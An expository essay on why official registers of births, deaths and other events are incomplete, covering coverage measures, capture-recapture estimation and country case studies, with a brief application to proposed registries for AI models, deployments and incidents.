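# Why registration systems miss what they are meant to count, and what this means for AI registries

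## Registers, coverage and how missing entries are counted

A register is an official list that an authority continuously updates, adding an entry whenever a certain kind of event happens or thing comes into being, such as a birth, a death, a new company or an injury in a hospital. Governments use registers to issue documents, collect taxes, plan services and find out who is responsible when something goes wrong. Most registers are incomplete. UNICEF reports that the births of 150 million children under age 5 worldwide, or around 2 in 10, are unregistered. Lawmakers have begun to create similar registers for artificial intelligence (AI), and older registers provide decades of evidence on how complete such lists are in practice.

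The registration of births, deaths and marriages has the most developed theory. The United Nations' *Principles and recommendations for a vital statistics system* (2013) define it as "continuous, permanent, compulsory and universal recording" of these events. A census is also universal, but enumerators carry it out at a single time, usually once every ten years. In a sample survey, interviewers visit only some households but can ask each one many more questions. Censuses and surveys both send people out to collect information, whereas an event usually enters a register only when somebody reports it or an official who sees it in the course of their work records it.

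People also have more at stake in a register than in a survey. The World Bank's *Interviewer instructions* for a survey question on birth registration tell interviewers to assure families that the authorities will never receive information about them. A register entry goes to the authorities by design. It may later prove a child's age or a widow's claim, but it may also lead to a tax inspection.

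Brazil keeps two registers of the same deaths, and comparing them shows how much the route into a register matters. For the civil registry, the family has to take a doctor's declaration to the registry office or, if no health professional knew of the death, go there with two witnesses. For the health ministry's Mortality Information System, hospital staff or local health authorities report the death. In *Estimating completeness of national and subnational death reporting in Brazil*, Costa, Montenegro and colleagues (2020) linked the two sets of records and estimated that in 2016 the civil registry held 96 per cent of the country's deaths and the health register 98 per cent. In the state of Maranhão the figures were 72 and 94 per cent.

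### Legal and real coverage

Those percentages measure coverage, the share of what belongs in a register that is actually recorded there. Statisticians often call this share completeness. The United Nations' *Handbook on Civil Registration and Vital Statistics Systems* (2021) instead uses "coverage" for the population to which registration law and procedures apply, and warns that confusing the two ideas leads people to misjudge how well a system performs. In some countries, for instance, registration law does not apply to fetal deaths, so a register there could hold every entry the law requires and still have no record of stillbirths.

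Legal coverage is the number of registered entries divided by the number the law requires. Real coverage divides the same count by the number of things the register is meant to reveal, including those the legal definition leaves out.

An imaginary city wants to know who sells cooked food so that it can trace outbreaks of food poisoning. It has 1,000 food sellers. The law requires registration only from the 300 with their own premises, not from the 700 who sell from carts and home kitchens. Of those 300, 270 register. Legal coverage is therefore 270 out of 300, or 90 per cent, but real coverage is 270 out of 1,000, or 27 per cent. Even if all 300 registered, real coverage would rise only to 30 per cent. The city could also raise legal coverage to 100 per cent by exempting the 30 businesses that failed to register, but this would add no entries to the register.

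A register can also include an event but classify it wrongly, so that a search by category misses it. In *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) searched the national death records for 1,086 killings by police in 2015 that the newspaper *The Guardian* had collected. They found 991, of which only 444 had the code for deaths caused by law enforcement, while 471 had the code for assault. The records therefore included most of the deaths but identified fewer than half of them as police killings.

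### Finding the denominator

Both ratios need a denominator, the true number of births, firms or incidents. The register cannot supply it, because nothing in the register shows that an unfiled event is missing. The United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2021) set a goal of registering 100 per cent of births and 80 per cent of deaths, but no country can show from its register alone that it has reached either figure. Statisticians get the denominator from a household survey, a demographic model or a second list.

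In a survey, interviewers ask the mother or caregiver of each child under five whether the child has a birth certificate or whether the authorities have registered the birth. UNICEF has collected such answers since 1999, in almost 130 surveys in about 50 low- and middle-income countries. Surveys can estimate coverage without a count of all births in the country. If 800 of 1,000 sampled children have a registered birth, coverage is about 80 per cent. The answers depend on what the respondent knows, and some published figures count only children with a certificate, according to the World Bank's *Indicator* page on birth registration. Surveys also miss babies who died before the interview. They are even weaker for deaths because, according to the United Nations principles, the death of the head of a household often breaks the household up, which leaves nobody to interview.

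A demographic model estimates how many events a population of a given size, age structure and health should have had. *Estimating the completeness of death registration* (Adair and Lopez, 2018) describes the simplest way to use one, which is to divide registered deaths by the total that the United Nations or the Global Burden of Disease study estimates for the country. This is quick and cheap, but any error in the model carries over into the coverage figure. When Costa and colleagues used the Global Burden of Disease totals for Brazil, the health register's coverage came out above 100 per cent in twelve states, most likely because the expected totals were too low. Nationally, estimates of all deaths in 2016 ranged from 1.31 to 1.37 million depending on the method, a spread more than twice the researchers' preferred estimate of the number of deaths the health register missed. Models of this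 kind can distinguish 50 per cent coverage from 90 per cent, but they are too coarse to distinguish 97 per cent from 99 per cent.

Dual-system estimation, also called capture-recapture, needs no model of the population. Biologists first used it to count wild animals. The statisticians Chandra Sekar and Deming proposed it for births and deaths in 1949, according to the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health, and American officials used it to check the 1950 census. It takes two separate lists of the same kind of event. Let A be the number of entries on one list, B the number on the other, and N the unknown total. If being on list B has nothing to do with being on list A, the entries on list B are a fair sample of all events. The share of them that also appears on list A should then equal list A's share of the total:

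shared / B = A / N, and therefore N = A × B / shared.

Suppose list A has 400 entries, list B has 300, and 240 events appear on both. List A includes 240 of the 300 events on list B, or 80 per cent. If it also includes 80 per cent of all events, its 400 entries are 80 per cent of the total, and the total is 400 × 300 / 240 = 500.

| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 240 | 160 | 400 |
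| Not on list A | 60 | 40 (estimated) | 100 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 500 |

The method adds the 40 events that neither list caught. One can also calculate this number directly by multiplying the number of events found only on one list by the number found only on the other, then dividing by the number found on both: 160 × 60 / 240 = 40. Feldman and colleagues did this with real data on police killings. They counted 487 killings that were both on the *Guardian* list and correctly coded in the official death records, 599 on the *Guardian* list only and 36 in the official records only. That gives about 44 on neither, and a total of 1,166. The official records covered 45 per cent of the total and the newspaper 93 per cent.

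The conditions for this calculation are hard to meet. Both lists have to use the same definition, place and period, which is why Feldman and colleagues first removed 60 of the newspaper's 1,146 cases. Clerks also have to match the entries correctly, although names are spelled in different ways and families misremember dates. If the clerks in the example missed 40 true matches, the overlap would fall to 200, the estimated total would rise to 600, and list A would seem to cover 67 per cent instead of 80.

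The assumption that the lists are independent causes the most trouble. Lum and Ball (2015) explain in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* that two lists yield three counts, while a model that allows for dependence between them has four unknowns. The data therefore cannot show whether the lists are independent. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) concludes that statisticians must design the lists to be independent.

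Lists that draw on the same source make coverage look better than it is. Suppose the true total in the example is 600. Independent lists of 400 and 300 would share 200 entries. But if the compilers of both lists read the same newspaper, cases in the news will tend to appear on both lists and other cases on neither, and the overlap might rise to 240. The formula then gives a total of 500, and list A appears to cover 80 per cent of cases when it really covers 67 per cent. If two rival political parties each record only their own dead, their lists will overlap too little and the estimated total will be too high. Lum and Ball report that, in practice, most dependence between lists of killings makes the estimated total too low.

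Their main example is an official estimate of killings by American police in 2003–2009 and 2011. The Bureau of Justice Statistics had one list of 3,620 deaths and another of 3,385, with 1,681 on both, and it arrived at a total of 7,427 by assuming independence. Yet 26 states had found the cases for one of the lists solely through the media, and a killing that attracts reporters is probably likelier to reach the other list as well. Lum and Ball borrowed measurements of dependence from five countries where they had three or more lists of homicides, which is enough to estimate it. The total rose to about 10,000, and the coverage of the larger list fell from 49 per cent to about 36. The size of this correction is much less certain than its direction. With the Colombian measurements alone, the middle half of the estimates runs from 7,931 to 13,965, according to Ball and Lum, in *How many police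 homicides in the US?*

Dependence between lists distorts estimates of coverage less when one list is nearly complete. In Lum and Ball's model, dependence multiplies the estimated number of events missing from both lists. A multiplier of roughly two and a half raises the Bureau's missing deaths from about 2,000 to nearly 5,000. Feldman and colleagues tested their result with a similar multiplier. Their estimate of missing deaths rose from 44 to 111, but the newspaper's estimated coverage fell only from 93 to 88 per cent.

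A third list helps, where there is one. Researchers can also merge lists that obviously feed each other. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* describes merging two official lists of deaths before comparing them with church records. In Brazil, Costa and colleagues made separate estimates for deaths of similar age, sex and place. They also found that the coverage of the two registers hardly correlated across municipalities, and concluded that the registers were only slightly dependent on each other. That check would not detect a death at home in a remote village that no doctor attended and no family reported, because neither register would include it. Their estimate that both registers missed only 1,929 of 1.33 million deaths is probably best read as a minimum, and they acknowledge that the poorest municipalities may have more missed deaths.

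### The registrant's choice

The registrant is the person or organisation that has to file. A simple comparison describes the decision. Registrants file when

perceived benefit + expected penalty for not filing > cost of filing + later burdens.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. The cost of filing includes fees, travel and lost working time. Later burdens are the consequences of being on the list, such as tax, inspections or blame. The benefit is what the registrant believes registration will bring, whether or not it does.

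Suppose a shopkeeper expects registration to bring 100 dollars in benefits. The fine for not registering is 500 dollars and the chance of being caught is one in ten, so the expected penalty is 50 dollars. Filing costs 40 dollars and will lead to 200 dollars in tax. Registering would bring 150 dollars in benefits and avoided penalties but cost 240 dollars, so the shopkeeper does not register. Abolishing the filing cost would not change the decision, because the tax alone is more than 150 dollars. Raising the chance of being caught to three in ten would change it, and so would another 100 dollars in benefits.

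The United Nations principles treat a law as necessary but insufficient, and they name the lack of incentives as the most important reason why people do not register births and deaths. They also warn that penalties can deter registration. A parent who is already late may have to pay a fine on coming forward, which adds to the cost of filing. The principles offer no measurements to support ranking incentives first, so that ranking remains a hypothesis for testing against the cases.

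Avoiding blame can be as strong a motive for incomplete reporting as money. *Strategic Bureaucratic Opacity* (2023) compares neighbouring American counties and finds 46 per cent more underreported police killings where law enforcement can certify the cause of death. Most often the death is recorded as a homicide of undetermined circumstances, so the entry exists but leaves out the police's involvement.

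The comparison also assumes that registrants know they have something to file, which is why UNICEF's interviewers ask mothers whether they know how to register a child. Sometimes registrants have no choice to make because somebody else sees the event and records it, as hospital staff do in Brazil. The cases of births, deaths, small firms, company owners and medical harm therefore test the effects of cost, benefit, enforcement and visibility to the registrar. They also provide figures for a four-step estimate of real coverage, which multiplies four shares together.

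The same questions apply to three registries for AI. One would list frontier models, the general-purpose models whose training takes more computation than a legal threshold, set at 10^26 operations in New York's law. Few organisations can afford to train one, so the registrar has few places to look. Another would list deployments, meaning each use of an AI system by a particular organisation for a particular purpose. Deployments may be as numerous and as hard to see as food carts, and an office that has bought software may not know that it has anything to register. The third would list incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The developer or user who knows most about an incident is often the one who would be blamed for it. Demographers can estimate how many deaths to expect in a population, but nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the number of AI deployments or incidents,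 so those denominators will have to come from surveys or from a second list.

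## Births: fees, distance and the value of a certificate

UNICEF's *The Right Start in Life* (2024) reports that only 77 per cent of children under five are registered worldwide, although births ought to be the easiest of the five cases to register. Parents seldom have a reason to hide a child, a certificate is useful for life, and a midwife or nurse often sees the birth. Of the 150 million unregistered children, 90 million live in sub-Saharan Africa, where coverage is 51 per cent. Another 55 million children are registered, according to their caregivers, but have no certificate to prove it. Some families lost the document and others could not afford it.

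UNICEF assembled these figures from data for 173 countries, mostly collected between 2014 and 2023, and used household surveys where official records were too weak. Our World in Data (2025) explains that these surveys count a child as registered if a caregiver says so. Some caregivers are mistaken. They may believe that telling a church or a village chief amounts to registration, or confuse a vaccination card with a birth certificate.

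In *Counting on birth registration*, Reed, Shabani and colleagues (2021) found that such confusion was common among 2,500 mothers interviewed as they left Muhimbili National Hospital in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania. The hospital issues only a notification form, which parents must take to the registration agency to get a certificate, but 45 per cent of the mothers said they already had a certificate. To limit such errors, survey teams name the national registration authority in their questions, and some ask to see the certificate. Surveys also miss places that interviewers cannot reach safely. In Nigeria's latest survey, interviewers had to skip more than 100 areas, where registration coverage is probably lower than elsewhere. Both problems suggest that the 77 per cent figure is slightly too high.

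UNICEF estimates that global birth registration rose from 63 per cent around 2008 to 77 per cent in 2023, and its *Birth registration steadily increases worldwide, but 150 million children still ‘invisible’* (2024) gives 75 per cent for 2019. The increase has slowed, and progress would have to be five times faster than in the past decade to reach every child by 2030. *Regaining Progress on Birth Registration Is Critical to Child Protection*, a 2025 article from the news agency Inter Press Service, incorrectly reports that the global rate has fallen over the past ten years. The UNICEF specialist quoted in the article speaks of stagnation, which is closer to the truth.

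Coverage did fall in some countries. In Chad, it dropped from just under 30 per cent in 2000 to around 12 per cent in 2015, then recovered to 26 per cent by 2019. The number of unregistered children can also grow while coverage is unchanged, because the number of births is growing. If coverage in each country stays the same, sub-Saharan Africa could have more than 100 million unregistered children after 2030.

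### From the birth to the entry

Getting a birth certificate usually takes four steps. A hospital, birth attendant or local official notifies the registrar of the birth, though this notification has no legal effect. A parent or other informant then declares the birth, the registrar enters it, and the registrar issues the certificate.

Under Tanzania's standard system, a parent or another member of the household must declare the birth at a district office within 90 days. They need the notification form and the names of the child and both parents. They pay 3,500 shillings, about 1.50 dollars, and return one or two weeks later for the printed certificate. Late registration cost 4,000 shillings in 2015, when many rural Tanzanians lived on less than a dollar a day, and travel added to the expense, according to Daily Sabah (2015). In Brazil, registration is free and the legal deadline is 15 days,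 or up to three months for families living more than 30 kilometres from a registry office, according to IBGE, the national statistics institute.

*Decentralization of birth registration to Local Government in Tanzania* (Sanga, Kabadi and colleagues, 2020) measured where families drop out of registration by comparing notifications and certificates with the number of births estimated from census data. In Dodoma and Kibaha, two districts with the standard system, health staff notified about 68 of every 100 births between 2012 and 2016, but only 24 ended in a certificate. Of the 76 births without a certificate, 32 were never notified, and officials already had a form for each of the other 44. The notified share is probably somewhat too high, because Kibaha's health facilities sent in more notifications than the estimated number of births in the district, perhaps because some of the mothers lived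 elsewhere.

Births at home dropped out of the registration process much earlier than births in health facilities. Health staff notified 84 per cent of facility births but only 6 per cent of births in the community, and fewer than 1 per cent of community births led to a certificate.

The confusion at Muhimbili may explain part of the loss after notification. A mother who thinks the notification form is a certificate has no reason to travel to the registration agency. Among the mothers there who knew they had no certificate, 91 per cent said they knew how to get one, and most planned to do so within 60 days. Reed and colleagues did not follow them up, but the low rates in Dodoma and Kibaha suggest that many mothers do not carry out such plans.

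### The reasons parents give

In surveys from 51 countries, 53 per cent of the mothers or caregivers of unregistered children said they did not know how to register a birth. The other 47 per cent knew how but had not done so. Information campaigns alone could therefore help at most about half of these families.

Money and distance are the obvious possible reasons why births go unregistered. UNICEF found that children in the poorest fifth of households are a quarter less likely to be registered than those in the richest fifth. In sub-Saharan Africa they are half as likely. Children in towns are around 30 per cent more likely to be registered than children in the countryside. The differences were far larger in Tanzania's 2015–16 survey, where registration coverage was 8 per cent in the poorest fifth and 65 per cent in the richest, and 16 per cent in rural areas and 50 per cent in urban ones.

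We cannot tell from these gaps which obstacle matters most, because the same families tend to face several of them. A poor rural mother is more likely to live far from the office and to give birth at home, and she may also have had less schooling. Birth registration covers 66 per cent of children whose mothers have no education and 83 per cent of those whose mothers have at least secondary education. In some countries, the law also prevents a mother from registering a child without a marriage certificate.

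Ethiopia shows that free registration can achieve little on its own. Parents there pay no fee, but IPS puts coverage at 3 per cent nationally and 24 per cent in the capital. Rural parents have to make several long trips to register a birth. Tariku Nigatu, a public health researcher, also told IPS that some communities think it unlucky to count a newborn as a person before it has survived its first weeks. Parents who believe this have a reason to delay registration even when it is free.

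### Brazil: free registration, then benefits that require a certificate

A law of December 1997 made birth registration free throughout Brazil. According to IBGE's *Number of children with birth certificates increases* (2009), the share of births still unregistered at the end of March the following year fell from 27.1 per cent in 1998 to 8.9 per cent in 2008.

An older set of estimates from the same institute makes it doubtful that abolishing the fee explains the rise in registration. AP's *One-fifth of Brazilian babies unrecorded* (2004) reported that 23.4 per cent of newborns were unregistered in 1993 and 21.6 per cent in 2003, six years after the law. In this set, coverage rose by less than two percentage points in a decade that included the end of fees. The older and newer estimates may rest on different calculations, so it would be wrong to subtract one from the other.

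IBGE credits the improvement to the free-registration law, awareness campaigns and the rule that families need a birth certificate to obtain social benefits. Bolsa Família, which has made monthly payments to poor families since 2003, greatly increased what a poor household could gain from having the required documents. If the older estimates are roughly right, most of the improvement came after the payments began. Free registration probably enabled poor families to respond to the benefits, but it does not seem to have brought many newborns into the register by itself. The figures do not separate the effect of the benefits from that of the campaigns.

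The law may have had a larger effect on people whose parents had missed the deadline years before. Registry offices recorded almost 1.5 million late registrations in 1998, more than a third of all registrations that year, compared with about 296,000 in 2008. The annual rate for newborns excludes these people. Without a figure for 1997, though, we cannot tell how many of them registered because it had become free.

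Coverage kept rising long after the fee was abolished. The share of births left unregistered fell from 4.21 per cent in 2015 to 0.95 per cent in 2024, according to IBGE. *Public Policies for the Elimination of Birth Under-Registration in Brazil (2008-2018)* attributes the success of a national policy in the decade to 2018 partly to joint action by public bodies and to standard documents and information systems. Such measures make registering easier even when it is already free.

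### South Africa: a grant for registered children

South Africa introduced a child support grant in 1998 and made a registered birth the main condition for receiving it. The grant is a substantial reason to register. In early 2026 it paid 560 rand a month for each of 12.9 million children (allAfrica, 2026).

To measure coverage, *Estimating completeness of birth registration in South Africa, 1996–2011* (Nannan, Dorrington and Bradshaw, 2019) counts the children of each age in the 2011 census and uses survival rates to estimate how many were born. If 95 per cent of children survive to the age of five, for example, 950,000 five-year-olds imply a million births five years earlier. The paper then compares the results with fertility rates and hospital records.

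By this measure, the share of births that parents registered in the year of birth rose from 25 per cent in 1996 to 76 per cent in 2008. The share registered by the end of the following year rose from 33 to 84 per cent. This rise is much larger than Brazil's, and the grant is a plausible cause.

But the grant arrived along with several other changes. The government extended the registration law to the former homelands, the territories the apartheid state had set aside for black South Africans. It introduced new notification forms in 1998, made them available in state hospitals at delivery, and had antenatal clinics explain the process to expectant mothers. These changes made registration easier and better known just as the grant made it more valuable. Nannan and colleagues also date the increase to the years after 1995, so some of it may have preceded the grant. They conclude that the grant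 played a role but do not estimate how large that role was. The grant was national, so there was no group of similar families without it for comparison.

Coverage by the end of the year after birth stayed between 82 and 86 per cent from 2004 to 2010, although parents could still claim the grant. Most parents whom the money could persuade had probably registered by then, and those who had not may have faced obstacles that a larger benefit would not remove.

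South Africa also has figures that look like coverage but measure how promptly births are registered. UNICEF once reported that the country registered 95 per cent of births within a year. Nannan and colleagues traced this to a calculation that divided registrations of that year's births by all registrations in the year. If 100 children are born and the parents of 50 register them at once while the others never do, the calculation gives 100 per cent because every registration is on time, but coverage is 50 per cent. Statistics South Africa's *Just under one million births registered in 2023* contains a newer figure of the same type, that 91 per cent of that year's 932,138 registrations were for births in 2023. This shows that most parents who register a birth now do so promptly, but it leaves out births that are never registered.

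### Tanzania: free registration at clinics and local offices

Earlier reforms in Tanzania had achieved little. The government moved registration to district offices in the 1990s and later made it compulsory for everyone, but Sanga and colleagues note that the certification rate remained at 13 per cent. Parents had little reason to make the trip, because the offices were inconvenient and there was little enforcement.

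In 2012 the government began testing a new system for children under five. Health facilities and ward offices, which serve small local areas, became registration points. Staff there register the child for free and write out a certificate by hand, which reduces the four steps to one. *Linking Civil Registration with Health Sector*, a presentation by RITA, the national registration agency, reports that the number of registration points rose from 108 to 11,193 and the average distance to one fell from between 80 and 140 kilometres to 5 or 6. In national surveys, coverage of children under five rose from 26 per cent in 2015–16 to 68 per cent in 2022, according to the *Tanzania Demographic and Health Survey and Malaria Indicator Survey (TDHS-MIS), 2022*.

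The new system spread district by district, so Sanga and colleagues could compare districts with and without it. The table gives the percentage of births that parents registered within 12 months.

| District | System | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodoma | Standard | 15 | 17 | 21 | 15 | 12 |
| Kibaha | Standard | 22 | 27 | 34 | 30 | 21 |
| Mbozi | Local from 2013 | 15 | 36 | 19 | 13 | 53 |
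| Iringa | Local from 2016 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 67 |

Coverage jumped in both districts in the year they adopted the new system, while the other two had no lasting rise. This is better evidence than we have from Brazil or South Africa, though four districts are few and the researchers chose them because they had suitable data. The comparison for 2016 also favours the new system a little, since the researchers extracted its data almost four months later. Iringa's starting figure looks too low. Iringa is a town, and it is hard to see why almost nobody there registered a baby when coverage in Kibaha was 22 per cent under the same rules. Some older certificates may be missing from the data. But a rise to 67 per cent would be large even from a base of 20 per cent.

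Parents no longer had to pay, travel far or come back for the certificate. Nobody tested these changes one at a time, so the gains can only be credited to all of them together. They were not enough to keep coverage up in Mbozi, where it fell to 13 per cent in 2015 even though registration was still free and local. Coverage recovered in 2016 after the agency retrained the staff, ran publicity campaigns and supplied better devices for sending in the data.

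Staff shortages and missing equipment can also mean that parents have to visit more than once, despite the promise of a single visit. At Temeke hospital in Dar es Salaam, part of the free programme, Reed and colleagues found that mothers had to return 42 days after the birth, because the custom there is to name a child at 40 days. Health workers had no formal job description for registration. They were supposed to send the details to the agency by mobile phone, but the researchers never saw this happen, and staff blamed trouble charging the phone.

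The new system also registered a much larger share of births in health facilities than of births in the community, 68 per cent compared with 20 per cent in Mbozi and Iringa. Families in both groups could register free of charge, usually within five kilometres. Much of the difference is probably due to whether a health worker was there to start the process, although mothers who give birth at home are also likely to be poorer and to have less contact with officials. Even so, 20 per cent is far higher than the rate of less than 1 per cent under the standard system. If every mother had given birth in a facility and registered at the same rate as those who did, coverage would still have been only 68 per cent.

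The programme's own early figures were much higher. U-Report Tanzania announced that coverage in the Iringa and Njombe regions had risen from 10.3 to over 95 per cent within four weeks of the launch in September 2016. The programme had registered more than 220,000 children against a target of just over 230,000, so it appears to have calculated coverage as a share of its target. Sanga and colleagues instead estimated births from the census and found that, by April 2017, parents in the town of Iringa had registered 60 per cent of the children born since 2012. The two figures cover different areas, but a town would normally have higher coverage than the countryside around it.

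Other African countries have had similar results from placing registration where health workers already see the child. Côte d'Ivoire built it into maternal and newborn care, including vaccination visits, and coverage rose from 65 per cent in 2012 to 96 per cent in 2021, though only around half of young children have a certificate. In Rwanda coverage stayed near 60 per cent from 2000 to 2015, then passed 80 per cent by 2020 after the government gave health staff and local officials the power to register births. UNICEF attributes Sierra Leone's success to a 2018 agreement that required health officials to register births. That example is weaker, because coverage had already climbed from about 50 to nearly 80 per cent between 2008 and 2010.

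### Whether benefits tied to papers exclude the poorest

When a benefit requires a birth certificate, families that are too poor or too remote to get the certificate lose the benefit too, and their children are often the ones who need it most.

The Children's Institute at the University of Cape Town found that 40,000 fewer children under six received South Africa's child grant in March 2023 than in March 2020. It names mothers' missing identity documents and late birth registration as causes of delay. Agência Brasil (2025), Brazil's public news agency, reports that only 0.51 per cent of young children there lack a birth certificate, but that the share among indigenous children was 5.42 per cent in the 2022 census. A certificate requirement that almost every family can meet may still exclude a group that the state has long served badly.

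Bolsa Família could have given every payment to the poorest fifth of Brazilians and still missed half of them. Reach Alliance (2021) cites a World Bank finding that nearly three-quarters of the programme's payments in 2004 went to this group. Defenders of the link can use this as evidence that such programmes reach the poor, but it shows only how the programme divided its money among the families it paid.

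A better reply is that a government wanting to pay poor families has a reason to make documents easier to get. *Documents, Please*, a study of Latin America, argues that the growth of social protection since the 1990s increased the supply of birth registration as well as the demand for it, and Brazil's campaigns fit that account. But the reply holds only where the government does make documents easier to get, and registration that may improve in a few years does little for a child who needs food now.

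The practical answer is to start paying the benefit sooner after birth. In GroundUp's *Researchers raise alarm about access to Child Support Grant*, a researcher named Hall proposes enrolling South African women during pregnancy, so that payments start as soon as they register the birth. Hall also wants the department that runs the register to expand its presence in maternity clinics, where mothers could register the baby before going home. Registration may not be the only obstacle, and Hall also asks the social security agency to investigate its own enrolment process.

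## Deaths: who has a reason to report them

Unlike a birth certificate, which a child can use for life, a death certificate is useful only to other people. Registers hold a smaller share of deaths than of births. *Assessing the policy utility of routine mortality statistics* estimates that civil registries recorded 70 per cent of the world's deaths in 2019. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* gives a lower figure of 59.8 per cent for 2015–19, about double the 30 per cent of the late 1970s. It estimates 6.5 per cent for sub-Saharan Africa, where coverage of births is 51 per cent.

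### Dividing registered deaths by expected deaths

Karlinsky (2024), in *International completeness of death registration*, gathered official counts of registered deaths in 193 countries for 2015 to 2019. A first version by Karlinsky in 2021 covered 139 registration systems. The denominator is the average of three estimates of how many people died in each country. They come from the United Nations, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), the American research centre behind the Global Burden of Disease study:

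coverage = registered deaths / average of the UN, WHO and IHME estimates.

The results range from practically complete registration in Europe to less than 1 per cent in Nigeria and Uganda. Peru registered 96 per cent of deaths in 2019 and Kenya 60 per cent. For most African countries Karlinsky found no count of registered deaths, and left the entries blank instead of entering zero because the data may exist unpublished. Coverage also varies widely within countries. In India's own statistics, it is 100 per cent in Delhi and Kerala, 52 per cent in Bihar and 21 per cent in Manipur.

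The three estimates of expected deaths can differ widely. For the United Arab Emirates in 2019, the highest is more than twice the lowest. Karlinsky's coverage figure of 42 per cent implies about 8,900 registered deaths, and the table divides this number by each estimate.

| Source of the denominator | Expected deaths | Coverage (per cent, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| UN | 13,552 | 66 |
| WHO | 20,932 | 43 |
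| IHME | 29,113 | 31 |
| Average of the three | 21,199 | 42 |

The UN's statistics division lists the country's coverage as 100 per cent. Karlinsky suspects that the models are inaccurate for the Gulf states because so many residents are foreigners, whose ages differ from those of the citizens. If most of the foreigners are of working age, fewer people die than the models predict, and true coverage is higher than 42 per cent.

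Even when the three estimates agree, they may all be wrong. They put coverage in Namibia at 100 per cent, but the country's statistics agency estimated more than 25,000 deaths in 2017, and using that estimate lowers coverage to 76 per cent. India's national estimate of deaths is lower than the other three, so using it raises 2019 coverage from 82 to 92 per cent.

The count of registered deaths can be wrong too. A UN yearbook listed over 820,000 for Bangladesh in 2018, when officials had probably registered about 196,000. The larger number was an estimate from a sample survey. With roughly 900,000 deaths a year in the country, using it would have put registration coverage at about 90 per cent instead of 22.

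### Asia and the Pacific

*Registering all deaths and causes of deaths*, part of a 2025 review by the UN's Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP), estimates that 6.9 million deaths a year go unregistered in the region, 21 per cent of the total. ESCAP's *New estimates* (2026), published a few months later, gives a much lower figure of 3.7 million for 2023, with 88.8 per cent of deaths registered, up from 74.3 per cent in 2018. Both publications imply about 33 million deaths a year, so the difference must lie in how many they count as registered. ESCAP also notes that data on deaths have become easier to obtain, so part of the rise since 2018 may reflect better reporting to the UN.

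The Pacific Community (SPC), a development organisation that works with the region's governments, reported in February 2026 that only 19.8 per cent of deaths in the Pacific are registered. Few countries are near that average. Eight report complete registration, Samoa has 92.1 per cent and Kiribati 80.7, while the Solomon Islands have 38.7, Vanuatu 33.3, Tuvalu 13.4 and Papua New Guinea 2 per cent. The simple mean of these 14 figures is about 76 per cent. The regional average is much lower because Papua New Guinea has most of the region's people and therefore most of its deaths. Around half of the countries had no national estimate of total deaths, so analysts had to use the UN's.

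### What a family can claim

In interviews for *Do we register our deaths?*, people in Ghana explained that a family needs a death certificate to withdraw a dead person's money from the bank. The family uses the certificate to get a letter of administration from a court, then takes the letter to the bank. Others registered a death to claim insurance or to meet the requirements for a burial. *Paper-based death record-keeping in Bangladeshi cemeteries* describes how, after a burial, families take the cemetery's receipt to the registration office to get a death certificate, which helps them claim land and other inheritance. Widows and widowers may also need a certificate to receive a survivor's pension.

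These reasons matter only to families with something to claim. In *Adult death registration in Matlab, rural Bangladesh*, Haider, Alam and colleagues (2021) asked households about 571 adult deaths since 2016. Families had registered 17 per cent of them, although registration is free within 45 days and costs less than a dollar after that. About half of the families that had registered a death wanted documents for an inheritance, and pensions and other benefits were the next most common reason. Of the families that had not, 72 per cent did not know that registration was important, and around 30 per cent did not know about registration at all.

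Haider and colleagues recommend information campaigns, but they also note that most rural men work in farming, trade or building, which seldom bring a pension, and that social programmes reach fewer than 30 per cent of the people they are meant for. Many families who think registration is unimportant may therefore be right, as far as their own interests go. ESCAP's *3.7 million deaths missing in official records* also notes that families often see no reason to register when no inheritance or legal benefit is at stake.

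In Matlab, registration covered 26 per cent of men's deaths and 5 per cent of women's. Property could explain much of this gap, since 70 per cent of men in Bangladesh own farmland but only 13 per cent of women do. The survey included only about a dozen registered deaths of women, too few to confirm this.

### Deaths that leave nothing to claim

India's National Family Health Survey of 2019–21 asked households about members who had died since 2016 and whether the family had registered the death. *Death registration coverage 2019–2021, India* (Saikia, Kumar and Das, 2022) analysed 84,390 deaths from the survey and found coverage of 70.8 per cent, well below the official 92 per cent for 2019. Some of the difference arises because the survey includes earlier years, when coverage was lower.

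Registration differed most clearly by age. Families had registered 35 per cent of deaths under the age of five and 80 per cent of deaths between 35 and 49. Verma and colleagues, whose analysis of the same survey appears below, put the figure for small children nearer to half, still far below that for adults. *Completeness of birth and death registration in a rural area* found the same pattern in Agincourt, South Africa, even as coverage rose between 1992–94 and 2010–14, from 12 to 51 per cent for under-fives and from 57 to 98 per cent for people aged 40 to 59. A small child leaves no land, pension or insurance, but money may be only part of the explanation. Saikia and colleagues also mention the stigma of losing a child, and when a baby dies in its first weeks the parents may not have registered the birth yet.

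In India, registration coverage falls to 72 per cent for deaths at age 65 and over, even though old people often have the most to leave to heirs. Verma, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Who gets counted?*, suggest that deaths at working age more often lead to claims for insurance, compensation or job-related benefits. Police also investigate most accidental deaths, which may prompt families to register them.

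Registration covered 52 per cent of deaths in the poorest fifth of Indian households and 87 per cent in the richest. Richer families have more to claim, but they also tend to have more schooling and to live in towns. Saikia and colleagues compared the odds of registration, the number of registered deaths for each unregistered one. After they adjusted for schooling, urban residence and other differences, the odds were still 2.4 times as high in the richest fifth as in the poorest.

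Families had registered 75 per cent of men's deaths and 66 per cent of women's. Verma and colleagues found that coverage was 57 per cent for men and 44 for women in the poorest fifth, and 89 and 85 in the richest, so the gap narrowed from 13 percentage points to 4. Some of that narrowing occurs because two rates close to 100 per cent cannot be far apart. When Verma and colleagues compared odds, the disadvantage of adult women was about the same at every level of wealth. It is therefore unclear whether families register a woman's death more readily when she has property.

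They also compared states. In Kerala and Goa, where women own nearly as much housing and land as men, the gap in registration is also small. But these states register almost all deaths, which leaves little room for a gap. Himachal Pradesh has a small gap in registration despite a large one in land ownership. The survey asked living adults what they owned, so it cannot show whether families are more likely to register the death of a woman who had land than of one who had none.

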